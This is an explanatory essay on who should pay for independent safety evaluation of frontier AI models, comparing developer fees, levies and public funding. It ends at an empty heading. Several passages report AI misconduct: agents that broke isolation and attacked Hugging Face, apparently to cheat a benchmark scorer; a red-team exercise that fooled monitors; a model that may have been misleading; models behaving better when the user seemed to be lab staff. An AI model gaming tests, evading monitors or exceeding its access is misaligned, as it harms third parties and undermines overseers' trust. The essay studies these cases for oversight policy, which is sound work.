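# Who should pay for independent safety evaluation of frontier AI models

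## What independent evaluation is and who pays for it now

In AI safety, independent evaluation means testing of an AI model, its safeguards or its developer's safety practices by an organisation that the developer does not own or run. Most of it concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their own models and publish some of the results at release, usually in a document called a system card. Outside evaluators repeat some of that work, run their own tests and occasionally inspect systems that the public never sees. They include non-profits, companies and a few government institutes.

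There is no agreement on who should pay independent evaluators. Donors, developers and governments all pay now, but it is hard to establish how much each contributes. Four arrangements could replace or extend the current funding. A developer could pay an evaluator it chooses. All developers could pay a levy into a common fund, with another body assigning the evaluators. Taxpayers could pay, or the customers and insurers who rely on the findings could.

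### What evaluators do

An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities tries to establish the most harmful things a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through work on a pathogen. An evaluator testing safeguards tries to defeat the measures a developer relies on, such as filters that block certain requests or software that monitors for misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, treats the two as stages of one risk assessment in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It says outsiders can confirm a company's claims, bring methods independent of the company's and add to its expertise.

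Independent evaluators test AI models for a wide range of abilities and behaviours. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams tested GPT-5 for scheming and deception, and for its ability to work alone over long stretches, plan laboratory biology and carry out offensive hacking. Some evaluators specialise, such as SecureBio, which concentrates on biological risks and assessed OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

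Some evaluators review the developer as well as the model, because a badly run company can still have a model that passes every test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. One reason they give is that a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

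METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, combined all of this in a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers had access to the companies' most capable internal models. They ran benchmarks and open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. They also collected incidents of misbehaviour, some of which the companies had reported to them privately, and examined how each company monitors its AI agents. One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a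 large one from an active investigation.

Few evaluators get that much inside access. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) makes the same point about developers' live internal systems. This is changing. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of "embedded" work, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell well short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

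### What the work needs, and what one job can cost

According to METR, skilled people are the scarcest input. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that growing the team was the central constraint on its research, because the people it wants could work for the developers instead, at rapidly rising pay. Access to unreleased models also brings confidentiality obligations. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts everything it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR. Evaluators also need computing power, for which an inquiry in the summer of 2026 gives a rare public figure.

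In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, through a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked for an outside inquiry. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

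METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the investigators had to work with. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The investigators could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

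Three people cannot read that much in six days, so the investigators had other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, read it for them. OpenAI raised the cap on their use in steps from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models this way, which OpenAI supplied free. If all three investigators worked every day, that is about $22,000 of computing per person per day, excluding salaries.

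METR took no payment for the work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) says OpenAI supplied the credits that paid for the inquiry into its own agents. Both descriptions are fair, because METR could not have spent the credits on rent or wages, but it considers that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI assistance. The credits also determined which model the investigators used, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR wrote that it could not rule out that the model had lied or been misleading in some of its analysis. With a donor's money, METR could have bought time on a rival's model, if OpenAI had let the transcripts leave its control.

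### Where the money comes from

METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. The ban on employee donations is newer. In the post on staffing, Barnes had said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also listed the free model access that developers provide among METR's "conflicting incentives", but it still accepts that access and discloses it.

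Donations pay for most of the rest. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. The sums have grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND, would receive about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR. If METR had bought its own credits at the rate of the Hugging Face inquiry, about forty such inquiries would have used up that grant. By August 2026, METR had reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

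METR's success in raising $71 million is a poor guide to the rest of the field. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, invited proposals for evaluation research because it thought capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected of them. Other grants are much smaller. Founders Pledge, for example, gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of 400 members, for a public dashboard of evaluation results. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for an evaluation industry of any size. The $71 million suggests that METR's support is not too small, but that support could still be unpredictable, because donors who gave in one half-year may not give in the next.

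Developers also pay evaluators directly. OpenAI compensates its outside assessors with either funding or subsidised computing, according to a summary of its terms by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tracks industry trends, lists its clients on its *Support us* page. They include xAI, for model evaluations in 2025; Anthropic, for a small benchmark pilot in 2024; and a British government department, for consultations. METR also receives government money, through support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

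*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tried to map all publicly visible evaluations in the field. It listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards from frontier developers, then traced each one to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, the developers had done 68 per cent internally, roughly 353. That leaves about 166 done by everyone else, or a little over two per system card.

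Outside evaluation is even more limited than that number indicates, because the same evaluators recur from one developer to the next. Some of them take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Funding for outside evaluations comes mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the researchers found it significantly more concentrated than if funders had been allocated by chance. They argue for more disclosure, a wider base of funders and stronger institutions to connect the parties.

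The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer and an evaluator both keep a payment quiet, the evaluator looks more independent than it is, so the cases of developer funding on the map are a minimum. Unrecorded small donors make the funding look more concentrated than it is. Even a donor's name may not reveal the donor's interests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1, an independence standard from a forum of twelve evaluation organisations, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Developers also write the system cards, so an outside test that a developer left out would not appear. Counting evaluations doesn't measure money or effort, because an afternoon's benchmark run and a month of attacks by experts may each count as one.

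### Why nobody simply buys it

Ordinary markets supply plenty of testing, from crash tests to restaurant guides, but evaluation of frontier models doesn't fit this pattern well, for reasons familiar to economists.

A published finding about a model's dangers is a public good, meaning that many people can use it whether or not they paid for it. Each person or company that would benefit is therefore tempted to free ride by letting others pay. The developer can use the findings too, but it does not bear all the damage if its model goes wrong. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's tests but still suffered the attack. A company that counts only its own losses will buy less testing than the people exposed to its models would want.

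When the developer pays, the evaluator has a conflict of interest because it has a duty to judge fairly and another interest that could bias its judgement, whether or not it does. METR's own policy includes a practical test for such conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if the evaluator published every detail of the possible conflict. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test and asks whether METR and its peers would pass it, applying it to funding from donors with ties to the industry as well as from companies. Capture goes further than a conflict of interest, and occurs when an evaluator or its overseer has come to serve those it should check, or a single funder or political master.

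### Who pays, who chooses, who publishes

A developer that doesn't pay for an evaluation may still choose the evaluator and control what the evaluator can publish. Both powers affect the evaluator's independence, though people often discuss independence as if only the source of funding mattered.

The Hugging Face inquiry shows that a company can shape an evaluation without paying for it. Donors paid for METR's staff, and OpenAI paid no fee. But OpenAI asked for the inquiry, fixed the dates it would cover and added one of its seven questions. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were effective. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the high-level terms of the engagement. It limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that no redaction removed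 anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. It stood by its substantive claims but disclosed that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for access and editorial independence like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Changing who pays would not resolve this complaint, which is about publication and access.

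A developer's first choice is whether to have outsiders test its model at all. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing". The law can remove that discretion and still let the developer choose the evaluator. Under Illinois's SB 315, a large frontier developer must have an independent audit every year, but it hires the auditor itself. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government says evaluators should maximise transparency by default, but an evaluator can do so only as far as its agreement with the developer allows.

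The table sets out the usual form of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fee | The developer whose model is under test | The developer | Developer and evaluator, by contract |
| Levy | All frontier developers, through a compulsory charge | An assigning body | The assigning body, or the rules of the common fund |
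| Public funding | Taxpayers | A government institute or contracting agency | The government, within its laws on secrecy |
| Buyer pays | Business customers or insurers | The buyer | The buyer, who may keep the findings private |

Lawmakers could combine the cells differently. A statute could let the developer pay and choose the evaluator but still require full publication, or it could use a levy to pay evaluators that developers pick from an approved list. Philanthropy has no row because it determines only who pays. A donor can cover an evaluator's salaries for years but cannot require a developer to give the evaluator access.

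## The case for developers paying evaluators they choose

Companies that need an outside check usually hire someone to do it. A listed company hires the accountants who audit its books, and a bank hires the security firm that tries to break into its network. Frontier developers have begun to hire outside evaluators to check the safety of their models, and six large AI companies have told the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Supporters argue that this arrangement is fair and that it produces better testing sooner than the alternatives would.

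### Why the developer should pay and choose

One argument is that it's fair for whoever creates a risk to pay to check it, which environmental lawyers call the polluter-pays principle. The developer earns the revenue from its model, so taxpayers and donors shouldn't have to pay to find out whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. Charging the developer may also discourage it from building more dangerous models, because they need more testing and so cost more to release.

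Anthropic, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and argues that outside evaluators make its accountability easier to verify. Some of the industry's critics also hold developers responsible. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society on developers "whose costs are borne by the American people", though Pascal's remedy is legal liability and regulation.

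Fairness is a reason to make developers pay for evaluation, but it doesn't justify letting them choose the evaluator. A levy would also make developers pay, while giving someone else that choice. The case for letting developers choose therefore has to rest on practical advantages.

One advantage is access, since an evaluator learns more from a developer that wants to work with it. Good testing takes a lot of cooperation, according to the Frontier Model Forum. To repeat a developer's experiment, an evaluator may need a nearly identical version of the model and the full record of the original test, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. To find out what a model could do at its worst, it may need a version with little safety training. A review of the developer's methods helps most early, while the developer can still change them.

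A statute that compels a company to hand over documents can't easily make its engineers explain them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

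The developer is also well placed to judge what expertise is needed to evaluate a model. Its staff are the first to see signs that a model has become unexpectedly good at a subject such as virology, and they can hire virologists to test it. The Forum wants developers to fit the assessment to the risk. An outside evaluator might only confirm that the developer's own tests were sound if the model is far from any dangerous threshold, but might also apply its own methods or attack the safeguards if the model is close to one. According to the Forum, few organisations can do this work, and few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. A central body that assigned evaluators in rotation might waste their skills on models that don't need them.

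But a developer that knows where its model is dangerous also knows which tests to leave out. An evaluator hired only to test the model's hacking ability, for example, won't learn much about its knowledge of virology.

Finally, developers can act immediately. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into the company. Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture six days later, and by 15 October it had begun giving METR's staff access. The yearly audits that Illinois requires do not begin until 2028. A levy would need a statute, a way to collect the money and a body to spend it, and developers would release many new models in the meantime.

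### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. An independent board committee oversees all of this and receives the auditor's reports.

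The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Reporting to the board is a modest safeguard, because the auditor answers to directors as well as to the managers who run the controls. This helps outsiders only if someone publishes the report.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Under the White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

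A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would check, which is an awkward order. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December hiring deadline by signing a contract and doing nothing else until the new year.

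No one enforces the deadlines either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If auditors adopt those standards, they will be evaluating their clients against criteria the clients wrote.

The accord's largest gap concerns the auditors. It calls for independent assessment, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the objection is still a good one. A developer could hire a small firm with no experience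 of frontier models, let it read only policy documents and truthfully report that it had an external auditor.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had already promised more than the accord calls for. In his essay, Amodei urged the industry to improve model capabilities more slowly and proposed that "embedded" evaluators work inside the companies to verify that they do. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings simply because they were unfavourable.

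Accenture was the first partner Anthropic named. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models and their safeguards and assessing whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends (alignment). Evaluators working inside a developer can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question employees.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than METR raises even at its recent pace. The figure covers capacity in general, so it doesn't measure what Anthropic pays Accenture, but it suggests that developers could expand the field faster than donors have.

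Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. It therefore supports developer fees only as a way to start until a better system exists.

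Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outside evaluators because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information would help attackers, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and share evidence and conclusions about the risks. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio is also evaluating Anthropic's models, and Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

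Anthropic also says in the update that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably passes the financial part. Even if Anthropic's entire $200 million a year went to Accenture in fees, it would be well under 1 per cent of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty is much smaller, and it employs the people whose jobs may depend on the contract.

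Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to Accenture's clients. A damaging report on Claude could cost Accenture sales as well as an evaluation contract.

METR's position at Anthropic weakens one of the arguments for developer fees. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it is getting the employee-like access that paid partners are supposed to get. Access depends heavily on the developer's willingness, but it doesn't seem to depend on the developer's payment. Anthropic could still let METR's staff in if a donor, a levy or a government paid their salaries. Neither these sources of funding nor voluntary fees resolve the harder question of what happens when a developer doesn't want evaluators.

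OpenAI's version is more limited. In November, the company agreed on a first phase with four assessors. It chose the assessors and compensates them in cash or computing, so an assessor that turned down the cash could still depend on OpenAI for computing.

Evaluators who work inside a company risk losing their independence, whoever pays them. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and become reluctant to criticise people who are now almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

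Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a more specific duty than the accord. A developer that signs must run its own tests and also have independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risk. The evaluators must have expertise in that risk and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

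The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. There are few qualified evaluators, so this exception could matter in practice.

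Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator and would normally pay it. The developer must attach any available outside reports to the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office, while respecting confidentiality and leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. The developer has to publish only a summary of the model report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

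Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce its rules for these models from August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mostly on disclosure. Developers design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, including how much they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies power to check their claims. It notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and argues that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

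Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires yearly audits by a "financially independent" auditor from 2028. Since the developer hires the auditor, the phrase can hardly exclude the audit fee itself, and more plausibly excludes shareholdings and other financial ties. How regulators and courts read it matters a great deal, because an auditor that owns no stake in a developer but earns half its income from it has a strong reason to keep that developer happy.

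California's SB 813 provides for a voluntary scheme in which evaluators can be designated as independent verification organisations, which gives them the state's approval. This helps developers and their customers tell serious evaluators from poor ones. But the scheme can't make a reluctant developer hire an evaluator, and a developer that wanted a designated one would presumably still choose and pay for it.

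The federal FRONTIER AI Act is still a bill, so it binds nobody. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. For now, the accord is the closest thing to a national rule, and it leaves developers to choose and pay their evaluators.

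### Keeping a paid evaluator honest

The main objection to developers paying evaluators is that an evaluator will soften its findings to keep the client. It can do this without lying, by accepting a narrow scope, giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous result, or describing a serious weakness as an opportunity for improvement. Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies have the same incentive, and their record offers some evidence of how strong it is.

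Competition can make the problem worse. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, warns that firms that do the work properly need protection from competitors that undercut them. Developers currently have limited ability to shop around for a lenient evaluator because there are few to choose from. If the money from Anthropic and Accenture expands the industry, shopping around will become easier.

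Removing the fee would not remove all the pressure on an evaluator, because it would still depend on the developer for access. METR was unpaid in the Hugging Face inquiry and still worried about discouraging future invitations. Supporters of developer fees can reasonably argue that every arrangement has this problem to some degree, and that the sensible response is better contracts and rules.

Accreditation is the broadest of the proposed safeguards. An outside body would set minimum qualifications, review samples of evaluators' work and remove accreditation from those that fall short. Desai recommends independent quality review along these lines, with accreditation where appropriate. Evaluators would have a reason not to soften their findings, because they may lose one client over a harsh report but could lose all of them without accreditation. This only works if the reviewers can see the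 confidential evidence behind a report, since they can't otherwise tell a lenient finding from a correct one.

Recusal applies to individuals, who step aside from work on a company if they own its shares or hope to work there. Such conflicts are common in a small field. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they show how easily people move between developers and work on overseeing them. Strict recusal would also shrink a pool of experts that is already too small.

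A ban on selling advice would stop an evaluator from assessing its own work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. This worry is realistic, because the Frontier Model Forum lists designing specialised tests for a developer and adding capacity to its internal teams among the proper uses of outside assessors. An organisation could do that work for one developer and evaluate another. A ban on all commercial dealings with the developer being evaluated would be harder on Accenture, which has a business deploying Claude.

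Fixed fees are simpler. The parties agree on the price before work starts, and the developer pays it whatever the evaluator finds. The developer then can't withhold money after a bad report, but it can still hire someone else the next year. A multi-year contract that was hard to cancel would reduce that threat, but it could also lock the developer into an evaluator that turned out to be poor.

Publication rights may matter most, because they let outsiders judge whether a report is too lenient, but redactions can make that harder. Some redaction is justified, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. Chiodo therefore goes too far in saying that a developer that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards makes the more practical point that redactions will be "a political and commercial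 question, not a technical one". Anthropic's promise not to suppress a finding for being unfavourable is hard to check if the company decides what counts as proprietary. A partial remedy is to let the evaluator state publicly whether a redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, as METR did in the Hugging Face inquiry.

The accord contains little of this. It requires independence without defining it and requires reports to go to a board committee, but it has no accreditation and no rule on conflicts of interest. Illinois also requires financial independence, and SB 813 adds a voluntary form of approval. The EU code sets minimum qualifications and lets evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality. Anthropic's own terms go further than the accord on shareholdings and publication, but Anthropic can change them.

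## The case for a levy on developers, with someone else choosing the evaluator

A levy would make developers pay for independent evaluation without letting them hire their own evaluators. No government has set up such a levy for AI. Three recent proposals either describe one in full or come close, and listed companies in the United States have funded the oversight of their auditors in a similar way for more than twenty years.

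### Why separate the payment from the choice

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls on developers to use evaluators that keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on the findings. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Under a levy, the assigning body awards that contract, and the developer owes the same amount whatever the report finds.

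Developers still pay for the evaluation, as the polluter-pays principle requires. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) supports this with economic research on safety regulation suggesting that a company engaged in a risky activity knows more about the danger than outsiders do but may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. For much the same reason, drug companies have paid fees towards the US regulator's review of their products since 1992.

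A common fund can also pay for work that no single developer would. It could pay once for a better test of whether a model is hiding its abilities, which all evaluators could then use. It could also pay a second team to repeat an evaluation that gave a reassuring result, which the developer has little reason to commission.

But a levy, like the donations that fund METR, doesn't give evaluators access to a developer's models, records and staff. Unless the levy comes with a legal right to that access, developers will keep much of their power over evaluators.

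Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, write that even a small levy could in some cases pay for a substantial expansion of the field. But they don't recommend any payment model, because little evidence exists on how the alternatives to developer fees perform. The best-known experiment involved pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, a setting very different from frontier AI.

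### Three proposals for a common fund

In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Alejandro Tlaie of SaferAI proposed an AI Assessment Fund inspired by the German inspection organisations known as TÜV. Those organisations began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Frontier developers would likewise set up the fund themselves. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.

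In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit private auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. An opt-in fee from industry would finance the work. They think recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide independent, expert oversight directly, so they want Congress to give the government a role in supervising private auditors.

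Kalkar and colleagues propose the only compulsory charge of the three, and so the only true levy. Their November 2026 paper is also the most detailed. The charge would go into a fund to pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), the kind of state-approved evaluator described in California's SB 813. Frontier developers would contribute first, and companies that use AI in their own products and services would join them as that part of the market grew.

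Some of these people work in evaluation and could benefit from the money. All four of the paper's writers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and each also has a post at either Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, which both work on AI evaluation. Two of them run a forum that develops evaluation methods, and the proposed fund would make grants for such methods. Tlaie builds tools for assessing cyber risks. These interests are a good reason to be sceptical of their claims about how much evaluation is needed and what it should cost. They matter less to whether a developer should choose its own evaluator, since evaluators can earn money either way.

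### Collecting the money

Each developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to the Assessment Fund. Koivula and Tlaie put this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies at mid-2025 spending levels, and compare it to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Five such companies would together contribute between $50 million and $250 million. The fund would grow automatically as the industry spent more. But a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own, so the rule would have to count rent as well.

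An independent non-profit would administer the fund, but developers would not have to join or stay. The clearinghouse's fee is also optional. A developer that expects a good report has a reason to pay a neutral auditor for one, but a developer that is hiding a problem can choose not to pay.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, shows how much independence a voluntary fund can provide. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust and cannot take the money back. This protects the board from a sudden cut. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust, so it has to worry about whether the company will do so when the money runs low.

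Kalkar and colleagues propose a statute that would require developers to pay in advance and let the fund pursue those that don't. A fund administrator would collect the money. It would be part of the body that approves IVOs but have its own governance, with no role for developers or evaluators. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and outside accountants would audit it every year.

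The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the evaluations themselves.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, incident investigations and retesting after a developer has fixed a problem. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto this work.
- Grants for shared methods and new entrants pay for training, reusable tests and better means of access.
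- Public reporting pays for publishing findings in aggregate.
- Administration and oversight pays for assignments, security, appeals and audits of the fund.

The reserve is the most valuable of these accounts because it lets someone check an evaluator's work without permission from the evaluator or the developer. But Kalkar and colleagues set no minimum share for any account. An administrator short of money could shrink the reserve to keep routine evaluations going, and a statute should probably prevent that.

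### How American companies pay for their auditors' overseer

The closest working model is the fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay most of the board's costs through an annual "accounting support fee", to which brokers and dealers also contribute. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* gives the 2026 fee as $306.0 million of a $362.1 million budget, with listed companies owing $280.3 million and brokers and dealers $25.7 million.

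The Act divides the listed companies' part by market value:

Company's fee = total fee on listed companies × (company's average market value over the previous year ÷ combined average market value of all the companies that pay)

A company with 1 per cent of the combined value would therefore have owed about $2.8 million in 2026. The board's rules exempt the smallest companies. The formula leaves little to negotiate, and a company can't lower its bill by complaining about its auditor.

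The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must approve the board's budget and fee each year. It approved those for 2026 in its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The SEC cut the fee by 18.4 per cent that year and, as CFO Dive reports, reduced the board chair's pay by 52 per cent and other members' pay by 42 per cent. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". In November, the board approved an even smaller budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

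A levy also doesn't fully separate the money from government budgeting. Companies fund the board, but its spending is still subject to automatic federal cuts. For 2026, the cuts withheld 5.7 per cent, or $20.6 million, according to Thomson Reuters, although a larger sum carried over from 2025 offset this.

The PCAOB shows that a government can bill thousands of companies, many of them rivals, for a common overseer. It is a much weaker precedent for having someone else choose the evaluator, because the fee pays only for the overseer, and each listed company still hires and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which a government could create without changing who hires the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would use a fee like the PCAOB's for a much larger purpose, paying for the evaluations as well.

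Britain offers a better precedent for having someone else choose the evaluator. Its Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". The regulator may appoint the expert itself, but the firm pays either way. The regulator can therefore choose the reviewer without a common fund to pay for the work. A government could use the same arrangement for AI while it worked out how to collect a levy. However, this would not pay for shared evaluation methods, and evaluators would still have to bill the companies they criticised.

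### Splitting a $60 million levy

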